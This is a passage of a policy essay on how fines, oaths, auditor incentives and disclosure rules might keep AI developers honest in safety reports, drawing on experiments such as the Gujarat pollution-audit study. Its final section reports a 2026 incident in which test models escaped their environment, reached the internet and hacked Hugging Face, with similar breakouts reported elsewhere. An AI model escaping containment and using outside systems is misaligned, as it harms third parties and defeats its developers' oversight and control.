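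Later studies of the same situation found the opposite. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 leisure centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and repeat offenders could lose their place. There was no comparison group, so the study cannot show which of these features mattered, or how much lateness would have fallen anyway.

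Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the Haifa situation to people online and asked how they would behave. A fine made them expect to be late less often and did not change their moral judgement of lateness. These hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but heavier fines also made full compliance more likely in the pooled tax experiments. Crowding out therefore seems possible but far from a general rule, and it is most plausible when a fine is small and replaces a vaguer threat. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late.

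Parents paid the day-care fine for something they did openly, whereas a developer that publishes a misleading system card deceives its readers, and most people would find deception harder to regard as a purchase. The information explanation applies more easily to safety laws. If a statute caps the fine at $1 million, a developer's lawyers know the most that one violation can cost in penalties, whereas before the law existed they might have feared a harsher response.

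### Professional roles and honesty oaths

People might apply different norms at work than at home. One of the experiments that Abeler and colleagues pooled tested this with employees of a large international bank. In 2014 Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal had them toss a coin ten times in private and paid them $20 for each toss they reported as a win. Some first answered questions about their job, and the others about everyday matters such as watching television. Those asked about everyday matters reported winning about 52% of their tosses, close to the honest rate of 50%, while those asked about their job reported 58%. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo later repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and did not find this effect. The original result may depend on the culture of particular banks, so it is a poor basis for predicting how employees of AI companies will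 behave.

An authority can appeal to a person's own norms by asking for a promise. Safety laws could do this by requiring a senior officer to attest that a system card is truthful. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth before they sent messages to another participant. The share of messages that were dishonest fell from 56% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The oath had a larger effect on lies that hurt the other person than on lies that benefited both.

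Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, ran a far larger test with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played a tax evasion game in which they earned income in a sorting task and the 35% tax went to the Red Cross. One group took no oath, and each of the other groups took one of 21 oaths.

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
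|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| A promise of honesty "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| A plain promise to give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| A promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The most effective oath named the exact act it covered. It worked almost entirely by making more people fully honest. Judging by the figures, those who still cheated hid a little over half of their income, about the same as cheaters who took no oath. Under stricter enforcement, by contrast, those who still evaded reported less income.

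The evidence that precise wording helps is only suggestive. Ten of the 21 oaths clearly beat no oath, but none clearly beat the plain promise once Zickfeld and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. Asking for the oath just before people reported their income, rather than at the start of the session, added about 3 percentage points. Oaths have also done less well outside the laboratory, where several trials against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud found mixed results or no effect. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, recommends specific wording but cautions that the results are hard to generalise to real tax returns.

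People who break an oath also change how they mislead. In *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), oaths greatly increased truth-telling, and the participants who broke theirs gave ambiguous answers instead of blatant lies that others could detect. An officer who has to attest to a system card might likewise refuse to sign a false score but approve a sentence about "mixed results".

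### Why moral letters achieve so little

Moral appeals in tax authorities' letters had less effect than threats, but this doesn't contradict the case for norms. The die-roll experiments measure how honest people already are, while the letter experiments measure the effect of one more message. Someone who already feels a duty to pay learns nothing new from a letter about duty. Many of the letters also went to people who had missed a deadline, a group that probably includes fewer people with a strong motive of their own to pay.

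Norms explain why so many people report honestly even when they would gain by cheating, and enforcement can still persuade some of the others. The letters show that an authority has trouble strengthening a norm just by appealing to it. Reminding AI developers of their responsibilities will therefore probably do little to make them more honest. A regulator could achieve more by changing the format of the report so that someone would have to state a plain falsehood to mislead it.

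### What AI companies did with voluntary promises

Frontier developers have already made promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) from theft, and report publicly on the models' safety. Simple deterrence theory predicts that a company will keep such promises only if it would have done the same things anyway.

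In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence that the company had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

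The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed most recently, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they are also mostly the companies with the most advanced models and the largest staffs.

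Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it scores the software company Palantir inconsistently. With either scoring, at least ten of the 16 companies got zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

For safety reports, the most telling contrast is within the commitment on public reporting. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five published the results of safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This pattern fits deterrence theory at least as well as it fits norms, since companies disclosed the most where disclosure was least burdensome. But a score above zero on the more burdensome items doesn't prove that norms had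 an effect either, because the study has no comparison group of companies that did not sign and so can't show what the commitments changed.

The scoring also measures published evidence rather than conduct. A company that protected its weights well but kept the details secret would score zero, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. A company could also earn a point for a safety evaluation that it described misleadingly. The study therefore shows how much companies disclosed about their promises, but not whether those disclosures were honest.

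Vague wording made the scoring harder. The companies had promised, for example, to work on "protecting children", without saying what would count. Meta earned this point for its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some companies also read their promises generously. Salesforce counted its rewards for finding security flaws, but did not say that they covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

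### Vague and precise promises

The developer with three weapons-test results might have promised to "test thoroughly and report responsibly". Its staff could leave out the bad result, call it an outlier, and still believe they had kept the promise. Neither deterrent to lying in the model of Abeler and colleagues would apply, because the staff would not feel they had lied and readers would have no reason to suspect them. A promise to publish every version of the test with its score would remove this excuse, because to hide the bad result someone would have to sign a list of two tests while knowing there had been three.

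If honesty depends on norms, we should expect developers to mostly tell the truth when they make precise statements, even about things nobody is likely to check. We should expect their reports to mislead through omissions, loose wording and generous interpretations instead. Developers should also tend to prefer vague promises when they write their own safety frameworks, and to change an inconvenient precise promise openly rather than break it in secret. Pressure from competitors could make such changes more common. These predictions are about the people who write and sign the reports, but companies may divide the work so that nobody feels responsible for the whole.

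The audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 could help test whether norms keep AI developers from lying. Deterrence theory also predicts omissions, because they are harder to punish than false statements, but under it a developer has no reason to be truthful about a number that no outsider could verify. The first auditors could compare system cards with test records that the developers never expected anyone to open. If the published scores are accurate but unfavourable tests are missing, norms are probably preventing outright lies. Frequent false scores would mean that the honesty students show in dice experiments does not extend to AI developers.

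## The case for auditor independence: who picks and pays the auditor matters

Comparing system cards with test records is only useful if the auditor reports what it finds. In a tax evasion game, the experimenters do the auditing and have no reason to lie. A third-party auditor, a private body that is neither the developer nor the government, depends on fees for its income. If the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the auditor may lose a client by writing a harsh report. Some economists therefore argue that honest reporting depends as much on the auditor's incentives as on the company's. Their best evidence is a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

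### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to undergo a private audit every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

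The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports.

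The Board, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

### The experiment

The researchers worked with the Board and included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for the audits. They randomly chose 233 of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

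1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen.
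4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

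### Readings just below the limit

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

The back-check readings were widely spread. They would have clustered just below the limit, as the auditors' readings did, if the auditors had been honestly reporting on plants that ran their equipment to stay barely legal. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had apparently written down a safe number without measuring anything.

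| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in the same range, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But auditors still misreported some results, recording far more readings just below the particulate limit than the back-checks found.

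The result can't be explained by more honest auditors being keener to work under the new rules. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. A stricter comparison, which used the gap between each firm's readings and the back-checks, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive alone.

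Gujarat's auditors routinely put false numbers in official reports. This does not fit well with the prediction that norms will lead people to mislead by omission and vague wording before they state a plain falsehood. Perhaps everyone in the system already regarded the reports as fiction, so a false number deceived nobody and may not have felt like a lie. If so, norms protect a reporting system less once it loses credibility.

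### Less pollution, but few more legal plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, excluding those in a parallel experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

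The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit had hardly changed. The Board's penalties explain this difference. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a true reading was likely to bring a severe penalty, as deterrence theory would predict.

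In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit report, even though the Board could close a plant for this. The worst polluters under the old rules seem to have been especially likely not to file. Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid filing, because there are few of them and a missing audit would be easy to notice.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules received all the changes together, because the researchers judged the sample too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment of auditors, the central fund or the back-checks.

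Two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, may each have made auditors more accurate. When the bonus began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

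Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still skip the measurements, or also take a bribe. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still attract clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs has to skimp on the work. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it. Gujarat later adopted only some of the parts, which provides a rough test.

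### What Gujarat did with the result

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012. Because the High Court had created the audit system, it also had to agree, and the changes took effect only in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so that neither the auditors nor the Board's officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed charge.

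According to 3ie, the new guidelines also said that someone would double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, nobody was re-measuring pollution on site, and officials were still reviewing the reports themselves. A former official told 3ie that the Board had adopted only the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. A shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

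In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed audit reports from 26 industrial sites in Gujarat, including power stations, refineries and cement plants. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its larger review of air pollution in the state, reports that the air readings in these audits did not match those from the state pollution control board's own inspections or, where plants had them, continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated total pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not questioned the auditors about the missing figures.

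This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The sites were mostly in heavier industries than the textile plants that Duflo and colleagues studied, and the review had no comparison group and did not report whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high. The finding still fits the argument that random assignment and fixed fees are not enough if nobody checks the auditors.

India's national government has since introduced environmental auditors nationwide. Its 2025 rules bar auditors from having any relationship with the companies they audit, but do not address the conflict of interest that payment creates, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Companies can also hire these auditors to check their own compliance.

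### Evidence from other markets

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who hires the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. In *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) created small markets in which participants played managers, investors and auditors. Managers could hire and fire the auditor in some markets, and investors could in others. Auditors gave in to managers less often when investors did the hiring. The stakes were small, as in most laboratory experiments, but the result shows that control over hiring can matter by itself.

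*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when the factory rather than its buyer paid for the audit. Nobody assigned auditors or payers at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Factories might also have improved between visits, which could explain why returning auditors reported fewer violations, but not the difference between payers.

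Less experienced and less trained audit teams reported fewer violations too. An auditor can fail to report a violation because it wants to keep a client or because it doesn't know where to look, and a rule that solves one of these problems may worsen the other.

### How Illinois arranges its audits

Under the Illinois law, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The statute bans financial stakes and forbids the developer from making the payment, or its amount, depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

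| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules in the experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Central fund | Developer |
| Fee | Negotiated, often below the cost of the work | Flat, and high enough to cover the work | Negotiated, but cannot depend on the result |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |
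| Back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None required |
| Repeat audits | At most three years in a row | New random draw each year | No limit |
| Who receives the full report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy |

Illinois's rules are close to Gujarat's old rules on most of the features that the experiment changed. The ban on result-based payment prevents a contract from paying extra for a clean report, but an auditor can still hope that a clean report will win it next year's contract. Gujarat's old rules also limited consecutive audits and included a certificate that the regulator could withdraw, protections that the Illinois audit provision lacks.

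Illinois does better on publicity than Gujarat, which kept its audit reports from the public. The auditor in Illinois has to describe its method and the information it reviewed, list the staff involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and have its lead auditor sign the report. Outside researchers will be able to read the redacted version and criticise a superficial audit, so an AI auditor with a reputation to protect has more to lose from a careless report than a pollution auditor in Gujarat had.

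How much outsiders can learn will depend on the developer's redactions. The developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The statute does exempt any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one. If it does not, officials will have to judge the auditor's work from the redacted version.

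The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may require it to read sensitive material on the company's premises and may restrict its note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for security, since leaked test results could help someone build a weapon. However, an auditor without copies will struggle to defend a disputed finding, and a second team could not check its work without asking the developer for the same records.

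Developers will have a reason to prefer mild auditors. The law firm Cooley warns companies that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators by exposing weak governance or gaps between written policies and practice. A developer can't lawfully ask for a favourable report, but it can choose an auditor known for cautious language.

If the Gujarat evidence carries over, most of the first Illinois reports will find that the developer has "substantially complied", with a few small deviations. That finding would be like a pollution reading just below the limit. Developers that really were following the law would get the same finding, so nobody could tell from the reports alone which developers had complied. In Gujarat, the researchers could tell false readings from accurate ones only because of the back-checks.

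In the case of the developer that left one of three weapons tests out of its system card, an auditor who found the missing result would have to decide whether the omission was a material deviation or a defensible scientific judgement. Both answers might be arguable. An auditor who hoped to be rehired the next year would have a reason to accept the company's explanation, while an assigned auditor on a fixed fee would lose nothing by rejecting it.

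Regulators could also monitor audit fees. The low fees in Gujarat were a sign that auditors were skipping measurements, and an AI audit that costs less than the staff time needed to review the test records would be equally suspicious. The Illinois statute does not require the audit report to disclose the fee.

### Paying auditors for the faults they find

In the inspection game, inspectors who gain more from catching a violation deter more violations, so a government might consider paying AI auditors a bounty for every fault they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this idea with a mathematical model of a market in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. The companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever strategies have earned others the most.

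They find that a bounty can backfire if companies learn which auditors are thorough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough audit costs 5 units more than a careless one and that the bounty for finding faults is 10. Companies behave safely when a thorough auditor is watching and cut corners when a careless one is. The thorough auditor then finds no faults, earns no bounty and loses 5 units. The careless auditor misses every fault but ends up with 0, so careless auditors do better and thorough ones die out.

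Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay auditors unless it discovers that they missed a fault they should have caught. With the same numbers, the thorough auditor earns 10 − 5 = 5. The careless auditor's clients are cutting corners, so it earns 0 if the government discovers every fault it missed. If the government discovers only 30% of them, it earns 7 on average, which is again more than the thorough auditor. In this example, the scheme works only if the government discovers more than half of the missed faults.

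Gujarat's bonus was more like this scheme than a bounty, because it rewarded auditors for matching the back-check whether the plant was clean or dirty. It also gave them no reason to invent violations, which a bounty might. To copy the bonus, Illinois would need some form of back-check to measure accuracy. Its ban on result-based payment applies to developers, so the ban would not stop the state from funding an accuracy bonus itself.

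### Too few qualified auditors

The most serious objection to copying Gujarat's scheme is that AI audits require much rarer skills. Pollution auditors followed standard procedures to measure about eight common pollutants, and about 40 firms were available for the experiment. An AI auditor has to judge whether a test of weapons knowledge was well designed and whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Few organisations can do this, and many of their staff have probably learned how by working for developers or testing models with them. Random assignment could give a developer an auditor that doesn't understand its systems, and the supply-chain data suggest that such an auditor would report fewer faults.

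Proposals for more demanding audits would make these skills even scarcer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The Illinois law does not refer to these levels, and two audits that satisfy it could differ greatly in depth.

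Strict independence rules can also reduce the number of eligible auditors. India's national rules exclude auditors that have provided other services to the company. The same rule for AI could exclude organisations that developers have paid to test their models, and these may be the most competent candidates. Illinois bans a "financial interest" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether past testing contracts would disqualify an auditor.

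But random assignment can be limited to qualified auditors. Gujarat drew only from certified firms, and a state could choose at random from the three or four organisations it considers capable of auditing a particular developer. California's registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, could be a starting point for that list if registration came to require proof of competence. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For example, a developer might keep the same assigned auditor for three years, without renewal. The auditor would then have time to learn the systems and wouldn't need to please the developer to be rehired.

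A small market could also help, because when only a few large auditors compete, each has a valuable reputation and may be reluctant to risk it for one client. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but point out that American financial markets had very few large auditors and rating agencies, and that this did not keep their reports reliable without oversight. The argument may be even weaker for AI. If ten developers shared four auditors, one developer would provide about 40% of an average auditor's income from frontier audits, and losing that client could threaten the auditor's survival.

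If assignment is impractical, a state could let developers choose their auditors and pay for back-checks from a common fund. Each year it might select two audits at random and send a second team to examine the same records. This team would have less need to hurry than Gujarat's back-checkers, because a preserved test record stays the same for years while a factory's emissions change from week to week. It would need the same access as the first team. With so few qualified organisations, it might come from one of the auditor's competitors. A competitor would have little reason to overlook mistakes, but it might exaggerate them, or go easy on an auditor that could be back-checking the competitor's work the following year.

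## The case for disclosure: publishing results and reporting one's own violations

Until the Illinois audits begin, most outsiders will know only what developers choose to publish about their models. Some economists think voluntary publication could be enough to produce honest reports. If readers treat a missing test result as a bad one, every developer with a decent result has a reason to publish it. The government then needs to do little more than stop companies from publishing false results.

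### Why silence should look bad

Economists call this prediction unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each worked it out in 1981. Suppose five developers have tested their models for the same danger, and their safety scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each can publish its true score or stay silent. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. Every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible.

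| Scores of the silent developers | Average that readers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst developer is silent, and readers know exactly what its silence means.

The argument weakens if publishing has drawbacks. If legal review and lost secrets hurt a developer as much as losing 0.8 points would, the one with a score of 2 would gain only half a point by separating itself from the one with a score of 1, so both would stay silent.

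It weakens further if readers don't know whether a score exists. Suppose each developer has an even chance of having run the test and would be equally likely to get any of the five scores. Developers that never ran it would have scored 3 on average. If developers with scores of 1 and 2 stay silent too, the best guess about a silent developer's score is about 2.6, so both do better by not publishing.

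Developers decide which tests to run for their safety reports, so when a system card contains no result for a weapons test, an outsider often can't tell whether the test went badly or never took place.

### What people infer from silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling under conditions that favour it. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or sent nothing. Showing the number was free, and the sender could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should have shown it.

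Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. This benefited them, because many receivers who saw nothing guessed too high. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they believed. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Receivers' guesses also followed their beliefs, so many guessed too high because they were too optimistic about what silent senders were hiding, not because they were careless. This optimism persisted unless they received repeated feedback about the true numbers. A VoxEU column about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

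Readers of system cards get almost no such feedback. If a developer omits a bad result from a weapons test and no attack follows, nobody outside the company learns the score. Specialists who compare many cards may become more sceptical than the students in the experiment, but most customers won't read any. A legislature could make omissions easier to notice by giving all developers the same list of dangers and requiring an entry for each, even if the entry is "not tested". A developer would then have to lie to hide a bad result.

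Disclosure by AI companies doesn't look much like unravelling. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In that latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. If silence hurt companies, those at the bottom should have had the most to gain from catching up.

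Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, whose questions changed in 2025 and which does not cover the same companies every year. Most of its questions are not about safety tests. The December 2025 edition came out just before California's law took effect, so it shows how companies behaved when disclosure was mostly voluntary.

### Publicity as a deterrent

If the government announces violations itself, readers don't have to guess what silence means. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about violators. It issued them when the fine was at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

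OSHA's cutoff for press releases created something close to an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 probably differs little from one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. Nearby employers in the same industry complied substantially better and had fewer injuries, presumably because they had seen the news and wanted to avoid similar publicity. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

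Johnson finds signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Publicity may therefore have less effect where workers have little power or never hear the news. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Johnson said the decline of unions and the struggles of local newspapers might limit its effect.

Frontier developers should be sensitive to this kind of pressure. They are few, they follow news about one another closely, and they depend on specialists whom a rival would gladly hire. Investors may also react to bad news. But OSHA's press releases publicized violations that its inspectors had already found. California has given no office the job of checking system cards, so officials will rarely have anything to announce. The figure of 210 inspections also comes from an economy with a vast number of workplaces, so it can't be applied literally to an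 industry of perhaps ten companies.

Some laws make companies report their own violations. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report that lists any violations of drinking-water standards, and large suppliers have to mail it to them. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that having to mail the reports cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Complaints, local politics and embarrassment are more likely reasons than the fear of losing customers, which probably explains little of the drop because households can seldom switch suppliers.

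Some of the improvement may have been only in the reported figures. In 2009 Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead reported that Massachusetts suppliers were avoiding violations by taking more samples than the rules required. A large supplier broke the rule on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. Three positive samples out of 40 is 7.5%, a violation, but 20 more clean samples would bring the rate down to the permitted 5% without making the water any cleaner.

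An AI developer could do much the same with a weapons test that came out above its limit. It could rerun the test with several new set-ups and publish an average that falls below the limit. This is another reason to make developers publish the score of every run.

### A lower fine for those who confess

Companies can also report violations to the regulator privately. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out that the regulator can persuade them to do so by fining companies that report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet.

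Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the authority discovers 10% of violations. A violator who stays silent then pays $100,000 on average. If the fine after a confession is $95,000, a risk-neutral company does better by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs nearly as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate the companies that confessed. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full fine.

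The fine is rarely the only cost, however. A company should report itself if

s + c < p × (F + L)

where s is the reduced fine, c is whatever else the confession costs, p is the detection probability, F is the full fine and L is whatever else the company loses if someone finds out. Suppose that lawsuits and lost customers would cost $2 million either way. Silence then costs 10% of $3 million, or $300,000 on average, while a confession costs more than $2 million. The company would keep quiet even if the authority waived the fine completely.

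Bad publicity gives developers a reason to avoid violations, but also a reason not to report their own if confessing would bring the same publicity. California avoids some of this conflict by keeping incident reports confidential.

Competition authorities have used such a scheme for decades. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it escapes the fine. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) tested this in the laboratory in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*. Leniency deterred participants from forming cartels, but it also made the surviving cartels more stable. A cartel member has a particular reason to confess because a partner might do so first. A developer that hides a test result has no such partner, although an employee or an outside victim might expose it.

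Evidence from real companies also suggests that confessions depend on enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In the formula, recent enforcement raises p and immunity lowers s. A regulator that never inspects anyone should therefore expect few confessions, even if it offers generous terms.

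A company can also report only the violations it has noticed. If violations cost a company more once it knows about them, a reduced fine for reporting them may not be enough to make it look carefully.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

California's reporting rules faced an early test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI itself announced the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

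California's law did not require any of these announcements. The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident makes this easier to understand:

- Model theft, tampering and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but they broke into computers and did not physically hurt anyone.
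- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once the risk has materialized, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt. This comes closest, but escaping through a security flaw is not necessarily deception. The episode must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which leaves room for argument.

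The duty to publish a system card did not apply either, because it begins when a developer releases a model and these models were experimental. New York and Illinois share most of California's definitions, so a similar attack might fall outside their incident rules too.

OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that companies will report themselves. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Since Hugging Face already knew, OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures may be better evidence, if no outsider was about to expose those incidents. They also fit unravelling, because one company's admission of a breakout gave readers a reason to wonder about the others.

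In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin writes that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. California alleges that in the preceding weeks escaped agents were also misusing other organisations' resources. The proposal might not cover that misuse unless the agents also put confidential information at risk.

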